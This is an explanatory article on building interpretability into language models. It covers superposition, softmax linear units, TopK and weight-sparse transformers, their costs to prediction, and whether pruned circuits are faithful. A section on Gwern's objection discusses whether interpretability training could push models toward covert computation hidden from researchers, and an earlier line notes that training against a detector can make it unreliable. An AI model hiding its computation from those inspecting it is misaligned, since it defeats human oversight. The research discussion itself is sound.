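# Training Language Models to Be Interpretable: What It Costs in Prediction and What It Changes in the Model

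## Why readability and prediction can conflict

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly one part affects another, until those probabilities fit a very large body of text. Training does not optimize for how readable the network is, so a model can write working code even though nobody, including its developers, can explain in much detail how it does so. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to explain the internals of such systems.

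Most of this research studies a model after training has finished, but developers can also act earlier. They can add something to training that pushes the model toward internals that are easier to read, or they can leave the model alone and train a second, simpler model to imitate it. The model that people want to understand and use is the target model, and the imitation is a companion approximation. The two approaches carry different risks, though people often discuss them as one idea. Changing the target model can make it predict worse, while a companion leaves its predictions unchanged but may describe it wrongly.

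### Measuring prediction

Next-token loss is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual next token, averaged over all the tokens in a text. It is measured in nats, and lower is better.

Suppose a text continues with three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The three losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 0.223 nats, so the average is about 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.46 would have the same average loss. If the average loss rises by 0.1 nats, that probability falls by about a tenth, to 0.42. On real text the loss never reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know which of several reasonable words a writer would pick.

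Training loss is the loss on the text the model learned from, and held-out loss is the loss on text that developers kept out of training.

### Features, and why they overlap

As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. Where the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, researchers call each position in the list a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these numbers, such as the text being in French or a word being plural. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions and committed to none, though they wrote with one in mind: roughly, a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large model.

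Some neurons conveniently stand for one feature, especially in image models, but such neurons seem to be rare in large language models. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. A feature more often looks like a direction in the space of activations, which is a particular pattern across many neurons. The standard example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". If features 1 and 2 have directions W₁ and W₂ and are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, then the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, plus a similar term for each other active feature.

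A space with 1,000 dimensions can hold only 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more features than it has dimensions if some of their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, in which one active feature makes others with overlapping directions look slightly active too.

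Elhage and colleagues studied when that tradeoff is worthwhile by building networks small enough to understand completely. Each network compresses n artificial features, x, into m numbers, h = Wx, where m is smaller than n. It is trained to recover the features from h as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by that feature's importance. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

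One set of runs had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network began to store additional ones in directions that were not at right angles, starting with the less important. At first it stored these in pairs, with one feature's direction exactly the negative of the other's. Without the ReLU, the network never stored additional features, whatever the sparsity.

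A case small enough to work out by hand shows where the benefit comes from. It uses the same setup but is not one of the paper's experiments. There are two equally important features and a single dimension, and each feature is active with probability p.

- **No overlap.** The network stores feature 1 perfectly and always guesses the average for feature 2. The expected loss is p/3 − p²/4.
- **Overlap.** The network stores feature 1 as a positive number and feature 2 as a negative one. If only one of them is active, the ReLU removes the false signal on the other and the recovery is exact. Errors occur only when both are active at once, and the expected loss is p²/3.

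With p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 without overlap and 0.003 with it, so a rule against overlap makes the loss about nine times as large. With p = 1, the loss is lower without overlap, at 0.083 compared with 0.333. The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. Sparse features are rarely active at the same time, so letting them share space adds little loss, and the network doesn't have to drop one of them.

Language is probably on the sparse side of that line, because most properties that a model might track, such as a mention of a particular person, are absent from most sentences. If so, a model of limited width lowers its next-token loss by overlapping its features, and a developer who forbids overlap removes one way the model reduces that loss. This is an inference from Elhage and colleagues' demonstration of superposition in small networks, which used synthetic data and a reconstruction loss. They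 said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

### Tools for reading a model

Overlap affects the main tools of interpretability differently. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's activations. To build one, researchers run the model on sentences labelled, for example, as past or present tense, record the activations, and train the classifier to predict the label from them. A probe can use a direction spread over many neurons, so it can work even when individual neurons are polysemantic. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not whether the model uses it.

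A circuit is the subset of a model's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Overlap between features is a bigger problem for tracing circuits, because the weights can connect two features that share dimensions even when the connection serves no purpose in the computation. Someone tracing the circuit then has to tell these accidental links from real ones. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the accidental links interference weights and consider them a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to reasoning about the model as a whole.

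The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the overlap. It is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features, chosen from a dictionary with many more features than the layer has neurons, and then reconstructs the original activations from those few. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. In effect, the SAE runs the toy network of Elhage and colleagues backwards, trying to recover the sparse features from the compressed numbers. It is a separate approximation of one layer and normally does not affect the model itself. Its reconstruction is imperfect, however, so if researchers replace the real activations with the reconstructed ones and run the rest of the model, the next-token loss usually rises. The size of that rise is called the loss gap.

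### What a penalty costs

Developers who want to change the target model itself usually write the goal into the training objective:

L_total = L_LM + λR

L_LM is the next-token loss. R is the interpretability objective, which is supposed to be lower when the model is easier to read. For example, R might be the number of active neurons or an SAE's error in reconstructing the activations. λ is the weight on R.

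Adding λR to the objective cannot lower the best achievable training loss, L_LM. Let θ₀ be the weights that minimise L_LM alone, and θ_λ the weights that minimise L_LM + λR. No weights have a lower L_LM than θ₀, so θ_λ can at best match it. Since θ_λ does at least as well as θ₀ on the combined objective, L_LM rises by at most λ times the fall in R.

The trade is easiest to see with a single weight. As an illustration, and not a description of any real model, let

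L = (θ − 1)²/2 and R = θ²/2.

L is lowest at θ = 1, where it is 0 and R is 0.5. The penalty pulls θ toward 0. Setting the derivative of L + λR to zero gives θ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, θ moves to 0.91, the loss rises by 0.004 and R falls by 17%. With λ = 1, θ moves to 0.5, the loss rises by 0.125 and R falls by 75%. The heavier penalty cuts R about four times as much as the lighter one, but raises the loss about thirty times as much. A smooth loss is flat around its minimum, so a small step away from it adds almost no loss, while R is already falling at a steady rate.

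In practice, a penalty may harm prediction less than this suggests, or even improve it. The argument above concerns training loss, but developers care about performance on new text, and a penalty can keep a model from fitting accidents of its training data. Suppose that in the toy case the best value for held-out text is θ = 0.8, with held-out loss (θ − 0.8)²/2. Training without a penalty then gives a held-out loss of 0.020. The light penalty reduces it to 0.006, while the heavy one overshoots and raises it to 0.045. Real training runs also stop well short of the best achievable loss, so a penalty that happens to make optimization easier could lower even the training loss.

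Another reason some gains in readability don't worsen prediction is that very different weights can produce the same outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a model's word embeddings, apply the inverse to the weights that follow, and get identical outputs, even though the model's individual dimensions now represent something else. A penalty that only chooses among such versions leaves prediction unchanged. Readability and prediction conflict when every low-loss version is hard to read, as in the one-dimensional example above, where no weights could both avoid overlap and match the loss of the overlapping solution.

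The discussion so far has used R as a stand-in for interpretability, but a model can lower R without becoming any easier to understand. Suppose R is the average size of the activations in a layer. The network can halve every activation and double the weights that multiply them, which halves R and leaves the computation unchanged. Less trivial versions of this problem come up whenever R depends on a tool, since the weights may adapt to the tool. For example, training a model against a detector can make the detector unreliable.

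### Which weights receive gradients

A gradient determines how training changes each weight to lower the objective. The surest way to tell what a method does is to check which weights receive gradients from the interpretability objective. Here θ denotes the weights of the target model, φ those of the companion, and D the mismatch between the two models, such as the difference between their outputs.

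| Arrangement | Gradients to the target (θ) | Gradients to the companion (φ) |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target only | From L_LM + λR | None: there is no companion, or its weights stay fixed |
| Train a companion only | None from D | From D |
| Train both | From L_LM + λD | From D |

When only the target changes, R may still involve a second network, such as a probe or an SAE trained beforehand. The gradient then passes through that network to update θ, while φ stays fixed. The explanation comes from the model that people will use, and any loss of prediction accuracy caused by R occurs in that same model.

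Training a companion separately does not affect the target. Developers can build the companion years after the target finished training and discard it if it turns out badly. But its explanations describe φ, so developers need separate fidelity tests to check whether they also hold for θ.

When both the companion and the target receive gradients, the companion learns to imitate the target while the target becomes easier to imitate. D can shrink because the target does the same work in a simpler way, or because it has stopped doing things that the companion could not copy. D alone does not distinguish these cases. The companion also describes the altered target, which may differ from the model that ordinary training would have produced.

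### A disagreement about the price

Quintin Pope proposed a joint arrangement in the comments on *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*, a forum post predicting that AI systems will redesign their own architecture and learning algorithms, and that interpretability will fail as a result. He suggested training several smaller "secondary" models, with different architectures, to imitate a large "primary" model. Developers would then train the primary model to make the secondary models better at imitating it. Pope hoped that representations that many different models can learn easily would also be easier for people to read.

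Another option is to keep the students, leave the primary model's objective unchanged, and add a module that translates the model's internal representations into something more readable. Pope thought this was a bad idea. He compared it to training only the final classification layer of a pretrained language model, which leaves the layers beneath it unchanged.

He expected the full version to have only small drawbacks, and thought its benefits might outweigh them. He argued that a company whose best model is good at teaching other models can transfer its abilities to smaller ones that are cheaper to run. He also argued that a more modular network might learn faster, because tangled dependencies make it harder for the parts of a network to use one another's outputs and for gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, to find changes that help. As evidence, he cited work in which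 researchers took the matrix that turns a model's final layer into words, applied it to the middle layers, and got readable words there too. He granted that being readable to gradient descent is very different from being readable to humans.

The post expects that training the students will take compute and that any side objective imposed on the primary model will detract from its main one. It argues that the brain already uses a form of distillation (one network learning to imitate another), since the hippocampus replays experience to train the cortex. Yet the regions most involved were among the last that neuroscientists came to understand, so compression does not seem to make a network interpretable by itself. The post accepts that sparsity can help with both capability and interpretability, but says it would be surprising if the same amount were best for both. In the toy case, some value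 of λ may well improve held-out loss, but there is no particular reason why that value should be large enough to make the model readable.

A related argument arose in a forum discussion of *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), an Alignment Research Center report on how to get a predictive model to reveal what it knows when the cameras it relies on may be showing something false. Those defending the report were willing in principle to change how the predictor trains, but only given an argument that its performance would not suffer, since polysemantic neurons might work better. They preferred to put the extra effort into a separate "reporter" attached to the predictor. If training the reporter takes 10% of the resources used to train the predictor, doubling that brings it only to 20%, while changing the predictor risks the whole system's performance. This reasoning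 is about the worst case, so Pope could still be right about typical cases.

Neither side in these threads ran an experiment, and Pope's example suggests they may be considering different cases. He imagined ten polysemantic neurons that together represent ten concepts, and argued that a student would learn more easily if each neuron represented one concept. That seems right, and the change might well be possible without worsening prediction, because ten neurons can represent ten concepts without overlap. But if there were a hundred sparse concepts, assigning one to each of the ten neurons would leave ninety unrepresented.

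## Softmax linear units: clearer neurons, with other features hidden

Before the work on toy networks, many of the same researchers tried to reduce superposition in real language models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed one function inside models they were training at the AI company Anthropic, then checked whether people could make sense of more neurons. The models still learned by minimising next-token loss, with no added penalty, but the new function made some ways of storing features less effective than others.

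### How the function favours single neurons

The models were transformers, the standard architecture for language models. In a transformer, attention layers move information between tokens, and MLP layers process the information at each token separately. The researchers had made little progress in understanding the MLP layers, whose neurons were often polysemantic.

An MLP layer computes a number for each neuron and then applies an activation function. A common choice is GeLU, which is approximately x * sigmoid(1.7x). The sigmoid is a fraction between 0 and 1, so each neuron passes on some fraction of its input, and that fraction depends on the neuron's own input alone. The researchers replaced the sigmoid with a softmax:

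SoLU(x) = x * softmax(x)

A softmax raises e to the power of each neuron's input, then divides each result by their total across the layer. The resulting fractions add up to one, so a large input to one neuron reduces what the others can pass on.

Suppose two inputs to a layer of eight neurons each add up to 4. The first, (4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0), is all in one neuron. Since e⁴ is 54.6 and each of the seven zeros contributes 1, the active neuron keeps 54.6/61.6 of its input and outputs 3.55. The second, (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0), spreads the same total over four neurons. Each of them keeps 2.72/14.87 of its input and outputs 0.18. A feature with its own neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over four neurons loses more than 80%. Later weights could amplify the weak signal, but they would also amplify everything else in those neurons.

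Softmax linear units (SoLU) seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but models using them performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. One would expect such losses if overlap between features helps prediction.

The researchers then added a layer normalisation after the SoLU, which subtracts the average of a layer's activations from each one and divides the results by their standard deviation. They hoped it would fix problems with the scale of the activations and make training easier. With this change, SoLU models predicted text almost as well as ordinary ones. The researchers compared the two kinds at sizes from 1 layer to 64 layers, or roughly 10 million to 50 billion parameters, with all other settings the same. Each SoLU model performed about as well as an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. The losses were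 between 1.6 and 3 nats, and in most cases they differed by no more than about 0.01 nats, which changes the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. On benchmarks, SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no overall trend. Training slowed by less than 1%.

### What the raters found

To measure readability, some of the authors spent one or two minutes per neuron looking for a pattern in about 20 text snippets on which it had fired strongly. They marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest firings. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

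In the models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons examined per model, that smaller increase is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. The researchers didn't know why the effect had weakened, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise, or that something about training deep models reduces the benefit.

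They also rated 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra normalisation but not the SoLU. Its share fell about halfway between the other two, so the softmax probably did not cause the whole improvement.

The readable neurons helped the researchers explore the models. One neuron in the one-layer model fired on base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. Because the model was so small, the researchers could read the neuron's effect on the next token almost directly from the weights. It raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words. In larger models, they found separate early neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and a middle-layer neuron for numbers that count people. They had made almost no progress on the early MLP layers of ordinary models, despite considerable effort.

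The ratings are weaker evidence than these examples because the raters saw mainly strong firings, and a neuron can respond to one feature when it fires strongly and to many others when it fires weakly. Elhage and colleagues later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about the measure, especially for comparing architectures. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation would usually have only one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely.

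### What the normalisation let through

The researchers rated activations from before the extra normalisation, but the rest of the model receives the normalised activations. The eight-neuron example shows how different the two can be. The figures below are for a plain normalisation, with no learned gain or bias.

| Input | After SoLU | After layer normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| (4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0) | 3.55 in the active neuron | 2.65 in the active neuron, −0.38 in the rest |
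| (1,1,1,1,0,0,0,0) | 0.18 in each active neuron | 1.00 in each active neuron, −1.00 in the rest |
| (4,0,0,0,1,1,1,1) | 3.19 in the first neuron, 0.04 in each of the last four | 2.65 in the first neuron, −0.36 in each of the last four, −0.40 in the rest |

SoLU makes the concentrated signal about 19 times as large per neuron as the spread-out one. Normalisation reduces this ratio to less than three, restoring much of the suppressed signal. In the third row, where both signals are present, the four neurons that carry the spread-out feature end up only 0.04 above the silent ones, compared with 2.00 when the feature occurs alone.

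Elhage and colleagues hypothesised that the real models behave similarly, with two tiers of features in a SoLU layer. Features that line up with neurons would dominate whenever they are present. Other features would have a large effect only when the neuron-aligned ones are absent and the normalisation scales the others back up.

The algebra shows how little the competition between neurons affects the finished model. Multiplying every activation in a layer by the same number does not change the result of a layer normalisation. All the neurons share the softmax denominator, so it cancels:

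LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x * exp(x))

A model that used x * exp(x) instead of SoLU would therefore make the same predictions. The denominator changes only the activations that researchers look at. The exponential can still make large activations swamp small ones in the same layer, as in the third row, because 4 * e⁴ is about 80 times 1 * e.

The researchers looked for hidden features by comparing the text that activated neurons at different strengths, before and after normalisation. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more examples didn't fit the apparent meaning after normalisation than before, particularly where the neuron was only slightly active. One author also sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", and found the same pattern. He knew which examples came from before normalisation and which from after, so his expectations may have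 influenced the count, but the researchers thought the effect was too striking to be an artefact.

The researchers called SoLU a "double-edged sword". It made some features easier to study, but it probably made other features that the model needs for prediction harder to study than in an ordinary model. Someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could miss those other features and believe they understood the whole layer. The researchers still considered SoLU an improvement, since they understood many more features than before.

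"Softmax Linear Units" also treats the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that models use superposition, because the loss improved once features could overlap again. That is a reasonable reading, but the researchers had added the normalisation to help with optimization, and better optimization may also explain some of the improvement. The paper claims that superposition accounts for at least part of the recovery.

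### Gwern's objection

Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who often writes about AI, called the result "extremely concerning for safety" in a comment on *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of the paper. Gwern asked whether all interpretability methods might encourage covert computation, so that the part of a network researchers can read looks simple while the important computation happens elsewhere.

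The comparison was with CycleGAN, a system that learns to translate images from one style to another and back. Developers found that it could hide details of the original image in faint patterns in the translated one, which made the original easier to recover.

Gwern made a similar argument about the field. Researchers win citations and funding for methods that produce readable models with almost no loss of performance, but some of those methods may succeed only because they are too weak to detect the model's remaining hidden computation.

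The history of SoLU fits this second argument fairly well. The version without the extra normalisation was clearly worse at prediction, so the researchers adopted the version that fixed this. Their rating method concentrated on strong activations before the normalisation, so it was unlikely to detect the return of hidden features. However, the same researchers looked for the problem and published their findings, so the selection that Gwern described did not stop them from noticing it.

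The experiment gives less support to the idea that interpretability methods in general produce covert algorithms. CycleGAN's training objective rewarded both translated images that looked right and recovery of the original, and hiding information helped with both. The SoLU objective did not reward looking readable, and the raters' judgments never affected the gradients. Most likely, the model learned to use small activations because they helped predict text and the normalisation made them usable. There is no evidence that the hidden features formed a separate algorithm, let alone a mesa-optimizer (a learned system that pursues an objective of its own), a possibility Gwern also raised. The features were also hidden only from someone looking at the activations before the normalisation.

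The experiment suggests that if a constraint on one part of a model leaves another route for useful information, the model may learn to use that route. To know whether this holds for interpretability methods in general, we would need to look at cases with other constraints, especially those where training directly rewards a model for looking readable.

### What became of activation sparsity

Some researchers have studied SoLU models. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) used a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer to test a method that automatically describes what activates a neuron. But the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU transformers uncommon and lists the method's dependence on them as a limitation.

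Another comparison used stitching, which connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a linear layer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that stitching a SoLU model to a GeLU model, in either order, raised the loss more than stitching two GeLU models together. The new function therefore changed how the models represent information, a difference that benchmark scores did not easily reveal.

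Anthropic's own researchers soon gave up on the approach. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features. To explain why, they gave the example of a model with a single neuron, which is either on or off, and text that contains one of four equally common features, each of which predicts a different next token.

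- **The neuron fires for one feature.** The model predicts that feature's token with certainty and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time. The loss is (3/4) ln 3, or about 0.82 nats.
- **The neuron fires for two features.** The model always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Mixing two features gives the lower loss even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes could not produce language models in which every neuron has a single meaning, and turned to sparse autoencoders instead. But the example depends on a shortage of neurons, and the conflict disappears with four neurons, one for each feature. Language probably has too many features to give each its own neuron, but a wider layer could still make neurons clearer.

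Researchers were still building activation sparsity into language models in 2025 and 2026, usually with a hard limit. A TopK function keeps the k largest activations and sets the others to exactly zero, so later rescaling cannot recover them. In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) applied this to the output of every layer except the last two, keeping 64 values out of 1,024 or 2,048. In their 24-layer models, validation perplexity (e raised to the average loss) rose from 11.76 to 14.96 at width 1,024 and from 9.33 to 11.63 at width 2,048. The loss therefore increased by 0.24 and 0.22 nats, far more than it did for SoLU with normalisation.

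Takahashi and colleagues describe accuracy on other tasks as largely on par with ordinary models, which is hard to reconcile with their results. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, accuracy fell from 56% to 31% at the smaller width and from 64% to 33% at the larger one, where guessing would give about 25%. Some other scores stayed about the same or improved, but on Winogrande the smaller models scored about 50% with or without sparsity, which is what guessing would give on its two-choice questions.

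Sparsity may worsen prediction less if the layer is also much wider. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer, of which at most 8 are active at once. They tested readability by having another language model describe each neuron and then use the description to tell which new examples activated it. That model was right 87% of the time for the sparse model's neurons, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for one with the same width. Guessing would give 50%. This is a better test than the SoLU ratings because the new examples were not limited to the strongest activations, although stronger activations were still more likely to be selected. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer as the ordinary model with the same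 loss. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that models this small mostly represent surface patterns and simple story conventions.

A wide layer need not take much more computation if the model can skip its inactive neurons. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) used a small network to select 8 neurons at a time from a very large pool. In experiments with up to 4 billion parameters, these models predicted text better than ordinary ones trained with the same amount of computation. The evidence for readability is more limited and comes from a four-layer model trained on children's stories, which often used similar selections of neurons for related words, such as names and pronouns.

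The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups training for sparse features with training for sparse weights and sparse attention as ways to build interpretability into a model's design.

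## Weight-sparse transformers: smaller circuits at a high compute cost

Even when only a few neurons are active at once, each one can still connect to everything in the layers around it, which makes circuits hard to trace. To limit these connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which most weights are exactly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept across many parts of the model, and a person has fewer connections to follow.

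### Training with mostly zero weights

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and were trained on Python code that larger models had written. Most have eight layers. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each position in the list is called a channel. In an ordinary, "dense" model, a neuron reads from and writes to nearly every channel.

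Sparse training adds one operation to each training step:

1. AdamW, a standard optimizer, adjusts all the weights to reduce the next-token loss, including those that are currently zero.
2. The training code keeps the largest weights in each matrix, whether positive or negative, and sets the others to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

Training selects the model's connections as well as their strengths. Suppose a matrix can have only two nonzero weights, and its four weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. An update, much larger than a real one, changes them to 0.8, −0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. The code keeps 0.8 and 0.3 and sets the others to zero, so the third connection replaces the second.

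A model starts out dense, and the fraction of nonzero weights usually falls linearly over the first half of training, reaching about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues also limited activations, allowing about a quarter to be nonzero at various points in the model, because mild activation sparsity improved the results further. They left one large component dense, a table of how each token affects the probability of the next. The table is easy to read, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

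As with SoLU, all the gradients come from the next-token loss, which doesn't reward the model for looking readable. The sparsity limit only restricts which weights the model can use.

### Finding and measuring circuits

To test whether the models were easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with a piece of Python code and two possible next tokens. In one task, the model must choose whether to end a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must choose whether ".add" or "+=" follows a variable's name, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

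For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it. They divided the model into nodes, such as individual neurons and the points where a layer reads from or writes to a single channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a mask that is either on or off. When the mask is off, the node's activation is fixed at its average over the training data, which is called mean ablation. The node then carries no information about the current input but still makes its typical contribution.

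The model's weights stay fixed while gradient descent trains the masks to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes that are on. Since an on-off switch has no useful gradient, the researchers substitute the gradient of a smooth curve. They then adjust the number of nodes until the task loss is 0.15 nats, compared with 0.69 nats for guessing. A loss of 0.15 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. Circuit size is the geometric mean, over the 20 tasks, of the number of edges that remain.

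Circuits in the sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with comparable pretraining loss. The gap was about the same for other task-loss targets. When the researchers removed only the circuit's nodes from the model, performance on the tasks fell sharply.

### Two prices

When the total number of parameters is fixed, making the weights sparser produces smaller circuits but raises the pretraining loss. The higher loss is to be expected, since neither a limit nor a penalty on the weights can lower the best achievable training loss.

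Adding channels and neurons to the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed reduces both the loss and the circuit size. A wider model can reproduce any wiring that a narrower one could use, and it can also spread the same number of connections over more neurons. Training for longer also lowered the pretraining loss, but it generally made the circuits larger.

Sparse models also take far more compute to train and run. Gao and colleagues estimate that they need 100 to 1,000 times more than dense models of comparable capability. At that rate, a training run that takes a day for a dense model would take between three months and almost three years on the same hardware. The 16-fold reduction doesn't account for this, because it compares models with similar losses, not models trained with the same amount of compute.

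Much of the inefficiency comes from the hardware, because AI chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Scattered nonzero weights don't fit into such blocks, so it is often faster to multiply all the zeros as well. Training also needs gradients for the zero weights, since any of them might become nonzero again. Better software could help, but the researchers argue that even specialised chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones. They consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way.

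In the forum post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the researchers calls the expense "a terrible cost". The researcher describes having to pretrain a new model as a downside that the team accepted because the circuits were so clean.

Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) used larger, less sparse models to predict steps in formal mathematical proofs. These models had about 416 million parameters, of which at most 90% were zero. Even the sparsest therefore had about 42 million nonzero weights, near the top of the range that Gao and colleagues had found manageable.

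Sparse activations may be easier to compensate for than sparse weights. A curve fitted to the story models that Korznikov and colleagues trained suggests that a layer needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons per layer falls from 64 to 8. But their method leaves the connections between neurons dense, so it addresses a different part of the problem.

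### Closing quotes and counting brackets

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is only a proxy for how well people can understand a model, so they also interpreted three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each.

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, one unit of an attention layer. The head computes a key and a value for each token, and a query for the current token. It then outputs a weighted average of the values, giving the most weight to tokens whose keys best match the query.

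The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. At the end of the string, the query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type. A positive result favours a double closing mark, and a negative result favours a single one.

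In the full model, the four main components of this circuit have only 41 edges, including the 9 that the circuit uses. The researchers were therefore optimistic that someone could understand the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Across the whole training distribution, some nodes had exactly one meaning, but others did not.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with "]" or "]]". An opening bracket activates a detector, and an attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far. The model uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. A second head then applies a threshold, and the model predicts "]]" if the average exceeds it.

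This method can misjudge how deeply a list is nested. In a hypothetical context of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens with no more opening brackets, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes only one bracket. In the 10-token context, an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list raises the average from 0.1 to 0.2, so the model closes two brackets instead of one.

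The researchers found both failures in practice. On long nested lists, the complete model made the predicted mistake, as did the pruned circuit and similarly capable dense models. This is better evidence than a small edge count because the explanation led to a correct prediction about inputs outside the original task. The dense models' failure suggests that they may also use some kind of average, although a different mechanism could also fail on long lists.

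The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the quotation circuit. After checking that some components seemed redundant, the researchers removed them by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The circuit's six channels have 283 edges in the full model, and the components they left out of the description have another 1,217. They thought the circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task.

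The circuit that tracks a variable's type was also only partly disentangled. When the variable is defined, one attention head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the variable appears again, another head uses the name to look up that token.

In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread across several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful to a model, or that much wider models might eliminate it. Some nodes also carry information in how strongly they activate. One node in the bracket task has three meaningful activation levels: outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list. Describing only when the node is active would therefore be incomplete.

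### Pruning can build a circuit that the model doesn't use

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks that involve choosing a pronoun, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. On a third task, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

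Drori then changed one of the pronoun tasks so that the correct answers made no sense. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods," the correct next token was "when", and after a similar sentence about a man, it was "is". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version of the task. There is no reason for a story model to have learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning probably created the behaviour by choosing which nodes to turn off.

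Another test involved choosing the pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two people always had different genders in the pruning data, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Yet many pruned circuits were almost always wrong on those sentences. Repeating the pruning from different random starting points could produce circuits that behaved completely differently.

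These experiments set inactive nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually made the circuits smaller. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, so the results may exaggerate the problem for the original method. Drori also blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training itself. Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that mean ablation is weaker than causal scrubbing, a stricter test of whether an explanation matches the computation. Manual experiments on the model also support their quotation and bracket circuits, but the 16-fold figure depends much more on pruning. Because both kinds of model were pruned the same way, some of the error may cancel out, though a more faithful pruning method could still change the ratio.

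### Explaining one weight at a time

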